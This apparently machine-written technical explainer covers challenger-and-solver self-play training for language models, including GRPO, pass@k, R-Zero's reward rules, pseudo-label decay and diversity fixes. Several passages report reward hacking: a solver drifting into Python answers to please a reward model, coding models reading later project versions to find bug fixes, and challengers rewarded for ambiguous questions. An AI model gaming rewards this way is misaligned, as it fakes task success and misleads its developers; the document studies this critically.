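# Challenger and solver training loops for language models, and their relation to debate

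## What challenger and solver loops are

A challenger and solver loop is a method for training a language model on problems that the model writes itself. One instance of the model, the challenger, writes a problem. A second instance, the solver, attempts it several times, and a training algorithm then adjusts the solver so that the attempts that count as correct become more likely. Most versions train the challenger too, with a reward for problems of the right difficulty. (Papers also call it the proposer, conjecturer, setter or teacher.)

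Debate is a related design in which the second instance, the critic, argues against a generator's answer instead of writing a question. A judge, usually a weaker model or a person, then decides which of the two has the better case. The judge's verdict is the training signal, whereas a challenger and solver loop gets its signal from checking the solver's answers.

Challenger and solver loops are a response to a shortage of problems with known answers. Fine-tuning, the further training that a model gets after it has learned from a large body of text, needs these problems, and people supply them slowly. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, collected the views of 18 people at AI laboratories and at the startups that sell to them. Several put the price of a single training task at $200 to $2,000, with rare software tasks at $20,000. They complained more about quality than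 price. One founder named "maintaining quality while scaling" as the worst bottleneck, because somebody has to manage the experts and check their work. The experts are also expensive, with recruiters advertising $400 an hour for lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

Some training methods don't use reference answers and instead reward a model for its confidence or for agreeing with itself. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Questioning Language Models* that somebody still has to write good questions for these methods. In their loop, the model writes the questions too.

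### The four parts of a loop

Every loop has a challenger, a source of answers, a filter and an update to the solver. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the challenger was a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. When prompted for a three-digit arithmetic problem at the start of training, it wrote 563 + 247 − 189.

Next the loop needs an answer to grade against. The challenger could supply one, but it starts as the same model as the solver and is just as likely to be wrong. A line of Python would give the ground truth, the correct answer as fixed by something outside the model, which here is 621. Chen and colleagues take a vote instead. The solver attempts the problem several times, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, which training treats as correct. Suppose that of eight attempts, five give 621, two give 631 and one gives 721 (both mistakes come from dropping a borrow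 in 810 − 189). The vote gives 621, which is correct. But if five attempts had made the mistake that leads to 631, the loop would have rewarded that answer.

The filter decides which problems enter the training set. It usually uses the pass rate, which is the share of the solver's attempts that count as correct. Here that is 5/8, or 0.625. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) keep problems with pass rates between 0.3 and 0.7, a range they took from an earlier system called R-Zero, so they would keep this one. Chen and colleagues use the same count to reward the challenger, which gets 1 unless the attempts all agree or all differ.

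The solver update comes last. It makes answers like the five that reached 621 more likely and answers like the other three less likely. The loop then repeats with the updated model. In the actual run, the challenger produced 673 − 145 + 98 × 2 ÷ 7 after ten steps and a problem with brackets and a cube after twenty.

The solver's accuracy also improved, rising from 0.791 to 0.948 on a separate set of three-digit multiplications and from 0.440 to 0.600 on linear equations, averaged over three training runs. A comparison run with a reward for the format of the answer reached 0.826 on multiplication and 0.553 on linear equations. So most of the gain on linear equations, but not on multiplication, may come from learning to present answers properly.

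Other systems fill the four places differently. *Absolute Zero* (2025) uses one model in both roles and sets coding tasks, whose answers come from running a program. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains separate copies of a model and sets theorems in Lean, a formal language whose compiler checks every proof. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), the challenger works from a few human-written examples, and the filter mixes human problems with the generated ones.

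### Reinforcement learning on a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, sampling each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens, so eight attempts at the same question can produce eight different responses. Reinforcement learning uses this variation to train the model without needing worked solutions. A grader gives each attempt a numerical score, called the reward, and the algorithm changes the model's weights to make the tokens in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less probable.

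The grader may be a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024) replaced the reward model with a verification function, a fixed rule that gives a set reward for a correct answer and none otherwise, and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR suits tasks like mathematics problems with one final answer, or instructions where a program can check whether the model followed them.

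*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also used rules instead of a learned reward model for reasoning tasks, because it had found learned ones vulnerable to reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that with one particular reward model, their solver began answering most requests in Python, even when code didn't help. Automatic checks can be hacked too. One of the people Barber and Denain interviewed described coding models that find the fix for a bug by looking at later versions of the same project. A challenger and solver loop has two rewards that can be hacked, and Bailey and colleagues blame the challenger's reward for the tendency of long runs to stall.

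A common choice for the update is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The method it replaced, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares attempts at the same question with each other. For a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

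$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The numbers below are for eight attempts, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Correct attempts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
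|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | none correct | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 5 of 8 | 0.625 | 0.48 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none wrong |

The row with five correct attempts repeats the earlier calculation. In the top and bottom rows, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator is zero for every attempt. The denominator is also zero, so implementations such as the one in *OR Else* (2026) add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. The advantage is then zero, and the problem makes no attempt more or less likely. (GRPO also includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which still applies but carries no information about which answers were right.) The solver therefore learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves, which is why so much effort in nearly every loop goes into targeting problems of intermediate difficulty.

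Dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to groups whose attempts mostly succeed or mostly fail. It multiplies each attempt's distance from the mean by 2 when half the attempts succeed, but by about 3 when only one in eight does. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias, but notes that leaving out the division also gives less weight to hard problems with a few correct answers, which may be the ones most worth learning from.

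### Pass rate and pass@k

A measured pass rate is only an estimate. If the solver's true chance of success on a problem is 5%, all eight attempts will fail about 66% of the time (0.95 to the eighth power), making a hard problem look impossible. Buyers of training tasks know this, and several told Barber and Denain that they ask for a pass rate of at least 2 to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

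Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

At $p = 0.05$ this gives 0.34 for eight attempts and 0.96 for 64. The difference can be large in practice too. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the programming model Codex solved 28.8% of 164 hand-written problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with 100 attempts at each.

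Two cautions apply to the formula. Putting a measured pass rate in place of $p$ gives a biased result, on average too low. The 2021 paper therefore draws $n$ attempts, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, counts the $c$ correct ones, and computes the chance that a random choice of $k$ from among them includes a success:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For the sum with five correct attempts out of eight, pass@2 comes to 0.89 by this method and 0.86 by the simple formula.

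Pass@k also has to be calculated for each problem and then averaged. On a test of two problems, one that the model always solves and one that it never does, the average pass rate is 0.5. Applying the simple formula to that average would give a pass@10 of 0.999, but the true figure stays at 0.5 however many attempts the model gets. A model can therefore raise its average pass rate by becoming more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, with no gain in pass@k at large $k$. Much of the argument over whether these loops teach new skills depends on the difference between these two measures.

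### From board games to written questions

Programs learned checkers, backgammon and Go by playing against themselves long before anyone tried this with language models. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned Go without training on any human games. Both players in these games have the same job, to win. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) used self-play in which the two players had different jobs, in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*.

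Their two players, Alice and Bob, are versions of one agent in a simulated world, for example a maze with a light switch and a door. Alice does something and stops. Bob must then undo what she did or, if the world can go back to its starting state, repeat it. If Alice takes $t_A$ steps and Bob takes $t_B$, the rewards are

$$R_B = -\gamma\, t_B, \qquad R_A = \gamma \max(0,\; t_B - t_A)$$

where $\gamma$ is a scaling factor. Bob does best by being quick. Alice gains when Bob is slow but pays for her own steps, so her best choice is the simplest task that Bob cannot yet do. In the maze she began with tasks that involved one object and worked up to two and then three. It mattered that she adapted: in a corridor of 25 positions, Bob learned far less well from an Alice who moved at random, since she never set him a long walk. On a harder task, steering a simulated worm towards food, self-play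 brought rewards sooner than rival exploration methods, though it ended at a level similar to the best of them.

The scheme works only in worlds that an agent can reverse or reset, which is a severe restriction. The benefit is that when Bob has to repeat what Alice did, she has already shown that the task is possible, and the state of the world shows whether he has succeeded.

*LongZero* (2026) describes two steps that led to challenger and solver loops for language models. After RLVR became the standard recipe for reasoning, researchers first replaced human-written answers with rewards based on majority votes or the model's own confidence. They then stopped using human-written questions too, and several challenger and solver systems appeared within a few months in 2025.

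A written question comes with none of Alice's guarantees. After 1,000 training iterations, the challenger in Kuba and colleagues' experiments asked for instructions to build a working submarine that dives to 100 metres on one 12-litre scuba tank. There is probably no good answer, yet a reward model will score every reply. In Go, by contrast, the rules fix which moves are legal and who has won. Dineen and colleagues argue that, because of this, a hard position generally has to be strategically demanding, and an opponent cannot stay challenging without getting better. But a challenger that writes free-form questions can earn reward with questions that merely confuse the solver.

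When a loop's problems are programs or formal theorems, a computer can check whether an answer is right, as it can in a board game, but it can't judge whether the question was worth asking. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that demonstrated improvement tends to be strongest where the check is strongest. They rank proof checkers as the strongest check and a model's agreement with itself as the weakest, and they present the relationship as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law.

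## R-Zero from start to finish

R-Zero relies on the weakest check in that ranking, a model's agreement with itself. The loop trains models in mathematics without human-written problems or an outside source of answers. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of the same base model, which has learned from text but has had no fine-tuning. It makes one copy the challenger and the other the solver, and trains them in turn. Most of the paper's analysis uses Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about four billion parameters.

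### Training the challenger

Each iteration starts by training the challenger while the solver's weights stay frozen. The challenger always gets the same prompt, which asks for a new competition problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. Each attempt that GRPO compares is therefore a whole question.

The loop checks the format before anything else. If the challenger hasn't put its question between the required tags, the reward is 0 and the scoring stops there. Otherwise the solver answers the question ten times, a vote sets the pseudo-label, and the loop works out the pass rate $p$ against it. The challenger's reward for difficulty is

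$$r_{\text{uncertainty}} = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

For seven matching answers this gives 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. The last column of the table shows the result of the filter used later in the iteration.

| Answers matching the pseudo-label | Reward | Passes the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 0.6 | yes |
| 5 of 10 | 1.0 | yes |
| 7 of 10 | 0.6 | yes |
| 9 of 10 | 0.2 | no |
| 10 of 10 | 0 | no |

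The reward is the same whether three answers match or seven. When seven match, the solver probably has a settled method and sometimes makes mistakes. When three match, the problem may be very hard, or it may be so badly worded that the solver interprets it differently across attempts. The reward can't distinguish these cases because $p$ measures agreement, although Huang and colleagues call it the solver's "empirical accuracy". Even a question that produces ten different answers gets a reward of 0.2, because the answer that becomes the pseudo-label always matches itself.

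The reason for putting the peak at one half comes from earlier theoretical work, which gives a lower bound on how much the solver still has to learn from a question:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(S \,\|\, S^*) \;\geq\; \frac{p(1-p)}{2\beta^2}$$

The left side measures how far the current solver $S$ is from the best possible solver $S^*$, and $\beta$ is a constant of the training method. The numerator is the variance of a reward that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. It equals 0.25 at $p = 0.5$, 0.21 at 0.7 and 0.09 at 0.9, so the bound is highest for questions that the solver gets right half the time. R-Zero rewards the solver for matching the pseudo-label, so $S^*$ is the solver that reproduces the pseudo-labels most reliably, including the wrong ones.

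With only this reward, the challenger could find one question of the right difficulty and write it over and over. R-Zero therefore subtracts a penalty for repetition. It compares every pair of questions in a batch using BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts shared words and short phrases, and takes 1 − BLEU as the distance between them. A clustering algorithm then groups questions whose distance is below 0.5. A question in cluster $C$, in a batch of $B$ questions, loses the cluster's share of the batch:

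$$r = \max\left(0,\; r_{\text{uncertainty}} - \frac{|C|}{B}\right)$$

Suppose a batch has 128 questions and 32 of them form one cluster. A question in that cluster with seven matching answers gets a reward of 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35. If it were alone in its cluster, it would lose less than 0.01. The penalty covers only the current batch, so the challenger isn't penalized for writing the same questions again in the next iteration.

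### Training the solver

After five training steps, the roles switch. The challenger is now frozen and writes 8,000 questions. The solver answers each question ten times, and a vote again sets the pseudo-labels. The filter adds a question to the training set only if three to seven of its ten answers match.

The released code seems to have a slightly wider filter. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), who include the first author of *R-Zero*, reran the code for *Questioning the Questions* and give the range as 0.3 to 0.8, which would let in questions with eight matching answers.

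Next the solver trains for 15 steps, making five attempts at each question and getting a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the pseudo-label. The filter's upper limit is useful because GRPO learns nothing from a question when all five rewards are identical. This happens 59% of the time if each attempt has a 90% chance of matching, but only about 6% of the time if the chance is 50%.

Huang and colleagues use the lower limit to improve the quality of the data, arguing that very low agreement often means that the question is ambiguous or the pseudo-label unreliable. But at the bottom of the permitted range, only three of the ten attempts reached the answer that training rewards. The rerun by Li, Huang and colleagues also gives a reason to doubt that filtering improves quality. By the fifth iteration, 39.5% of the challenger's questions were valid before filtering and only 27.64% afterwards.

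When the 15 steps are over, the updated solver becomes the frozen one and the next iteration begins.

### Gains and ablations

Three iterations raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.58 to 49.07, the 6.49-point gain that Huang and colleagues give in their abstract. Most of it, 5.48 points, came in the first iteration. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base gained 5.51 points, and two models from a different family, OctoThinker-3B and OctoThinker-8B, gained 2.68 and 2.11. The loop trains only on mathematics, but the 4B model's average on three tests of general reasoning also rose, from 26.34 to 31.15. This gain of 4.81 points is well below the 7.54 given in the abstract.

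The starting score of the 4B model is less certain than its final one. The seven benchmark scores that Huang and colleagues print for the untrained model average 39.5, not 42.58. When Li, Huang and colleagues ran their own tests, with a different model judging the answers, the untrained model scored 46.17 and R-Zero reached 49.10 at its best. The final scores in the two papers are close, but the gain in the second is only 2.9 points. An untrained model's score can depend heavily on how the test parses its answers, so 2.9 points is probably the safer estimate of how much the model improved at mathematics.

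R-Zero also seems to help when labelled problems are available. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the 4B model on labelled mathematics problems with and without running R-Zero first, and running it first added 2.35 points.

To see which parts of the loop matter, they removed one at a time:

| Version | Mathematics average | General reasoning average |
|---|---|---|
| Full R-Zero | 48.06 | 30.41 |
| Untrained challenger | 44.36 | 26.32 |
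| No repetition penalty | 45.76 | 27.56 |
| No filter | 47.35 | 24.26 |

Training the challenger made the largest difference in mathematics. A solver trained on questions from an untrained challenger gained less than 2 points over the base model. The repetition penalty added 2.3 points in mathematics and 2.85 in general reasoning.

Removing the filter lowered the mathematics score by only 0.71 points, which could easily be noise, since Huang and colleagues report a single score for each version and no spread over repeated runs. It lowered the general reasoning score by 6.15 points, to below the untrained model's 26.34. They attribute the loss to ambiguous and badly posed questions, but this doesn't explain why the score fell so much more outside mathematics when all the training questions were mathematical.

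The full system's score of 48.06 is also its score after one iteration, so these ablations probably cover only that iteration. If so, they can't show whether the filter or the penalty helps keep a longer run stable.

### The pseudo-labels become less accurate

The loop cannot measure how many of its pseudo-labels are wrong. To estimate this, Huang and colleagues took 200 questions that had passed the filter in each of the first three iterations and treated the answers of GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI, as correct. By this measure, 79% of the pseudo-labels were correct in the first iteration, 69% in the second and 63% in the third, so more than a third of the questions in the third iteration rewarded a wrong answer.

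The questions were getting harder at the same time. The solver from the first iteration, used as a fixed reference, answered 59% of the first set correctly, 53% of the second and 47% of the third. So the challenger was doing what its reward encourages, but the harder questions made the vote less reliable.

With 200 questions, each percentage has a margin of error of about plus or minus six points. The fall from 79% to 63% is too large to be chance, but the fall from 69% to 63% could be. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, and some generated questions have no correct answer. A second check used a sample of 500 questions, with Google's Gemini as the reference, and found lower accuracy throughout and a steeper fall. The table shows the results of both checks for the 4B model, along with its average score in mathematics.

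| Iteration | Mathematics average | Labels correct (GPT-4o) | Labels correct (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.58 | | |
| 1 | 48.06 | 79% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 48.44 | 69% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.07 | 63% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.52 | not measured | 42.2% |

The score kept rising through the third iteration, even though more than half of the labels differed from Gemini's answers by then. A solver can evidently learn something from very noisy labels, at least for a while.

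### The scores peak and then fall

The 4B model lost 2.55 points in the fourth iteration. Huang and colleagues also saw a decline in two smaller models from the same family. The 0.6B model peaked after one iteration and the 4B model after three, with the 1.7B model in between. The researchers conclude that using a larger model delays the decline but doesn't prevent it.

Longer runs support them. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) ran R-Zero for five iterations. Its 4B model fell from 49.1 to 42.9, almost back to the level of the untrained model. An 8B model also peaked early and then declined, but it finished at 53.1, still about 4 points above its starting score. The 4B model did much worse in the ten-iteration run by Li, Huang and colleagues, where it peaked in the third iteration and finished at 34.60, which is 11.57 points below the untrained model. Running the loop for too long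 can therefore leave a model worse than it was before training.

The link between size and the timing of the peak is plausible but rests on three models from one family.

### What causes the decline

Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong pseudo-labels are the main cause of the decline, because they found no level of label accuracy at which every model starts to fail. They report that the 0.6B model began to decline when 70.6% of its labels were still correct, whereas the 4B model tolerated an accuracy of 48.8%.

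This comparison is weaker than it looks, because it uses the label accuracy at each model's peak. The 0.6B model's score fell in the iteration after its peak, when 53.4% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model was still improving at 48.8%. The relevant gap is therefore less than 5 points. Wrong labels could also be the main cause of the declines without any common threshold, since a larger model may tolerate more of them. But label accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because it was nearly the same for all three sizes in each iteration, yet they peaked at different times.

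Huang and colleagues also tried a version of R-Zero in which a single 4B model both writes and solves the questions, and the results make the labels look more important. This version's labels were worse from the start, at 63.4% correct against 71.0% for the version with two models. Its score peaked at 47.31 in the first iteration and fell to 43.89 by the fourth. Across the eight iterations of the two versions, the score rose in the four where at least 48.8% of the labels were correct and fell in the four where at most 46.6% were. This fits a threshold in label accuracy for models of this size, but it is only a correlation, and other things were getting worse over the same iterations.

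One of them may be a loss of diversity. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model training only on its own output can lose variety or amplify its own biases, but they don't test this. Li, He and colleagues found some support for the idea when they asked GPT-4o whether R-Zero's new questions repeated earlier ones. The share it judged to be repeats rose from 71% to 84% over the run. They then penalised similarity to questions from earlier iterations, measured similarity by solution method instead of wording, and mixed some old questions back into the training set. With these changes, the 4B model kept improving through all five iterations and reached 52.59.

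Li, Huang and colleagues ran the most direct test of a cause, which concerned invalid questions, such as those with contradictory conditions or missing information. They built two training sets of 1,273 questions each, with 766 valid questions in common. The other 507 were invalid in one set. In the other set, a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, had repaired them while trying to keep the topic and difficulty the same. Training on the repaired set gave an average mathematics score of 49.91, compared with 46.54 for the original set. Everything else matched, so the 3.4-point difference must come from those 507 questions, though the stronger model may also have improved them in ways other than making them valid.

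Li, Huang and colleagues also compared two partial fixes over ten iterations. The version that checked only for validity declined slightly in performance but stayed above the untrained model. The version that checked only for repetition collapsed late in the run. This suggests that invalid questions do more long-term damage than repeated ones. However, the validity check relies on outside help, because the solver first learns to recognise invalid questions from about 1,900 examples that GPT-5.6-Sol labelled.

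None of this rules out the pseudo-labels as a cause, because the questions and the labels can make each other worse. A solver trained on invalid questions then votes on the answers for the next iteration. By the tenth iteration of the rerun, the solver's majority answer was correct only 2.06% of the time, even on questions that GPT-5.6-Sol judged valid.

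## How the challenger is rewarded and how its questions degrade

R-Zero's challenger receives the highest reward when half of the solver's answers agree. Other loops use different rules, and the choice of rule affects how hard the questions become and how they degrade.

### What the reward rules pay

The challenger in *Absolute Zero* earns more for harder tasks, as long as the solver sometimes succeeds. For a pass rate $p$, its reward is

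$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p = 0 \text{ or } p = 1 \\ 1 - p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Absolute Zero gives a reward of 0.9 for a task that the solver gets right in one attempt out of ten, and 0.1 for a task that it gets right in nine out of ten. R-Zero gives 0.2 for either. Favouring low pass rates makes more sense in Absolute Zero because it gets the ground truth by running a program, so a low pass rate means that the solver is usually wrong. In R-Zero, a low pass rate means only that the solver's answers disagree with each other.

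Because the reward drops to zero when every attempt fails, the number of attempts changes which tasks pay best. If each of $n$ attempts succeeds with probability $q$, the challenger's expected reward is

$$(1-q) - (1-q)^n$$

With eight attempts this peaks when $q$ is about 26%, and with 64 attempts when it is about 6%. So the rule favours nearly impossible tasks only if the loop makes many attempts at each one.

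Language Self-Play, the system that Kuba and colleagues built, sets the two roles directly against each other. The challenger's reward is minus the average reward of the solver's $G$ answers:

$$r = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

A reward model scores the answers here because the loop trains on general instructions. Kuba and colleagues say the method would apply just as easily to tasks with an automatic check. The challenger's reward would then be $-p$, which is highest for a task the solver never completes.

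In *SAGE*, the challenger also has to solve its own problem, and it earns a positive reward only when its answer is correct and the solver's is wrong. If that reward is 1, and 0 otherwise, a challenger that answers correctly has an expected reward of $1-p$, where $p$ is the solver's probability of being right. This is one more than it would get under Language Self-Play, but the difference disappears when the training algorithm subtracts the average reward. The two rules therefore create the same incentive among problems that the challenger can solve, but they differ on impossible problems, for which SAGE gives no reward.

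Prism is a variant of R-Zero that Mishra (2026) introduced in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*. Its reward peaks at a pass rate of 0.75 and is zero outside the range from 0.5 to 0.9. Mishra's reason is that easier questions give more stable updates. Such questions probably also have more reliable pseudo-labels, since more of the solver's answers agree.

| Rule | $p=0$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.9$ | $p=1$ |
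|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Prism, before its bonus for rare topics | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0 |
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Language Self-Play, with an automatic check | 0 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1 |
| SAGE, challenger right | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| SAGE, challenger wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(A pass rate of 0 can't occur in R-Zero or Prism, because both take a vote.)

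Language Self-Play and SAGE both reward the challenger most when the solver's pass rate is 0, where GRPO gives the solver nothing to learn from. This may matter less in practice than it seems. *SAGE* reports gains of up to 10% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and up to 8% on a programming benchmark, for models with one to four billion parameters. Removing the opponent while still checking answers by running code shrank the improvement by 40 to 70%. Competition between the roles therefore seems to account for about half the gain, and training on checked answers for the rest.

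The evidence for purely opposed rewards is weaker. Kuba and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model that could already follow instructions, and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of the original model. Since ties are possible, a model with no improvement would win a third of the time. Opposed rewards raised the win rate to 40.1%, close to the 40.9% from ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of prompts. But when they applied opposed rewards after this ordinary training, the win rate fell from 40.9% to 40.0%.

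To fix this, Kuba and colleagues added a quality score. A frozen copy of the original model marks each exchange out of seven, with points for a clear instruction and a useful answer, and both roles receive the score on top of their other rewards. With the score, the second experiment reached 43.1% instead of 40.0%. But none of the points depends on whether the request is possible. Their sample from iteration 500 is a sensible question about Montessori classrooms, but by iteration 1,500 the challenger was asking for a new programming language, including a compiler, in under 1,000 characters.

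### Why an ambiguous question can earn the top reward

Rewarding disagreement creates a different problem. Suppose the challenger writes, "A shop takes 20% and 10% off a $100 coat. What does the coat cost?" Taking the discounts one after the other gives $72, and adding them together first gives $70. The wording doesn't settle which is right, so a competent solver might give each answer five times in ten attempts. R-Zero's rule then pays

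$$1 - 2\left|0.5 - 0.5\right| = 1$$

The coat question earns the highest possible reward even though it has no right answer. A clear problem that the solver gets right seven times earns only 0.6. The coat question also passes the filter, and the solver then trains on whichever answer the loop picks as the pseudo-label, so five reasonable answers count as mistakes.

A better solver doesn't fix this, and the challenger has some incentive to write more ambiguous questions as training goes on. As the solver improves at percentages, it stops making mistakes on clear questions about them, so the challenger has to find something harder to keep its reward. Being good at percentages doesn't help the solver with the coat question, which is ambiguous. Training might teach the solver to prefer one reading, but the challenger can always find another ambiguous phrase.

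It's hard to say how often this happens. Dineen and colleagues ran a version of R-Zero that trains the solver on the challenger's own answer instead of a vote, and used GPT-4.1-mini to judge the questions that passed the filter in the last of five iterations. It rated about 90% of them as well posed, but rated the attached answer as correct for only 29% with the 4B model and 32% with the 8B model. In the rerun of R-Zero that used GPT-5.6-Sol as its judge, under 28% of filtered questions were rated valid after five iterations. The two studies may define a valid question differently, and the stronger judge probably detects more contradictions. In both, most of the training data was bad by the end, although ambiguity may be a smaller problem than wrong answers.

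One response is to keep R-Zero's reward but give it only for valid tasks. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) do this in *Skill Self-Play* because they found that the reward alone often led the challenger to write ill-posed or unsolvable tasks. For tool-use tasks, the challenger must supply a reference answer, and the solver's attempts must have a single most common answer that matches it. The coat question would earn nothing on a five-five split, but it would earn 0.8 on a six-four split if the challenger had chosen the more popular reading. The check also rejects any problem on which the solver's most common answer is wrong, including some of the hard problems from which the solver might learn most.

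### Questions that only look different

Even valid questions can become repetitive. R-Zero's penalty for repetition compares the wording of questions within one batch, so a challenger can avoid it by rewording a question or by reusing one from an earlier iteration. Li, He and colleagues call the result a "diversity illusion". For example, one question might describe chickens and rabbits with 35 heads and 94 legs, and another might describe motorbikes and cars that add up to 35 vehicles and 94 wheels. They share few words, but both come down to

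$$x + y = 35, \qquad 2x + 4y = 94$$

To detect this kind of repetition, their system, R-Diverse, has a coding model turn each question into a short Python program that solves it, with neutral variable names in place of the chickens and cars. A second model converts the program into a vector, and the similarity between two vectors measures how far the questions need the same method. The challenger then pays a penalty for resembling questions from earlier iterations:

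$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[s_{\max} - 0.5\right]_+ + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[s_{\text{mean}} - 0.25\right]_+$$

Here $s_{\max}$ is the similarity to the closest old question, $s_{\text{mean}}$ is the average similarity to all old questions, and the brackets turn negative values into zero. A question with a closest match of 0.9 and an average of 0.35 loses 0.25, which is half of R-Diverse's maximum difficulty reward of 0.5.

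With R-Diverse, GPT-4o's estimate of the share of repeated questions fell from 59% to 53% over five iterations, whereas with R-Zero it rose to 84%. The 8B model's average in mathematics rose from 49.18 to 56.46. Removing the penalty for resembling old questions lowered the 4B model's score by 2.71 points, and going back to comparing wording lowered it by 2.09. The questions stayed at the intended difficulty, as the solver that each set targeted answered 47 to 51% of them correctly by GPT-4o's labels. But more than half of the questions were still repeats, so R-Diverse reduces the problem but is far from solving it.

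Mishra measured variety by topic and calls the narrowing "curriculum collapse". Mishra used an embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together, to sort about 12,500 human-written competition problems into 128 clusters, then counted how many clusters the generated questions reached. The untrained model's questions reached 89 and R-Zero's only 65, so training had narrowed the challenger's range of topics. One cluster held 951 questions, nearly 50 times the average. Almost all of them asked for the smallest $n$ that makes one polynomial divisible by another, with small changes to the polynomials.

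Prism multiplies the reward for difficulty by a bonus for neglected topics:

$$1 + 5\,e^{-n_c/\bar{n}}$$

where $n_c$ is a running count of questions in the cluster and $\bar{n}$ is the average count across clusters. A question in an empty cluster earns six times its basic reward, and one in a cluster of average size earns about 2.8 times. Prism also starts each new challenger from the latest solver instead of the previous challenger. Its questions reached 107 clusters, although this is the same measure that its challenger trained to improve.

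The effect on scores is less convincing. Prism averages 52.5 on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.9 for R-Zero. Mishra says the R-Zero figures come from a new run under identical conditions, but five of the seven match the earlier published scores to two decimal places, which would be very unlikely in a new run. On MATH-500, Prism's advantage is 1.42 points, or about seven of the 500 problems. The result also depends on the weight of the bonus. With two of the four weights Mishra tried, Prism scored below R-Zero on the same test.

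### Blocking part of the challenger's vocabulary

Dineen and colleagues keep the reward unchanged but make it harder for the challenger to settle on a template. Their method, vocabulary dropout, blocks a random 15% or 25% of the model's tokens while the challenger writes a batch of questions, then picks a new set for the next batch. It never blocks tokens that the output format requires. The challenger can work around any one missing word, but because the blocked tokens change, it can't rely on the same phrases every time.

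They measured the variety of questions in several ways over five iterations of R-Zero. Measures of shared wording hardly changed, but the estimated number of distinct question types fell, mostly between the first and second iterations. The questions also became much easier between those two iterations. Their average pass rate rose from 0.50 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.71 to 0.92 for the 8B model, even though the reward peaks at a pass rate of 0.5. By the fifth iteration, only 6.4% of the 8B challenger's questions were in the range that the filter accepts. Blocking 25% of tokens raised this share to 17.6% and added about 15 distinct question types at both model sizes.

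The table gives the solver's average score on six mathematics benchmarks after the fifth iteration, over three runs.

| Model | Untrained | R-Zero | 15% blocked | 25% blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.1 | 38.3 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.9 | 39.4 | 41.1 | 43.8 |

The 8B model benefited from the heavier blocking, while the 4B model did worse with it than without it. Similarly, the number of filtered questions with correct answers roughly doubled at 8B, from 163 to 325, but barely changed at 4B, from 275 to 269. The share with correct answers fell at both sizes, so the method produces more noise as well as more variety.

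The 4.4-point gain at 8B warrants caution. Most of it comes from three small competition tests, and R-Zero's score on one of them has a standard error of 7.7 points. Two other methods, which only slow the challenger's loss of randomness during training, gained a little over 2 points each without much change to the length or structure of the questions. This suggests that more varied questions may not fully explain the 4.4-point gain.

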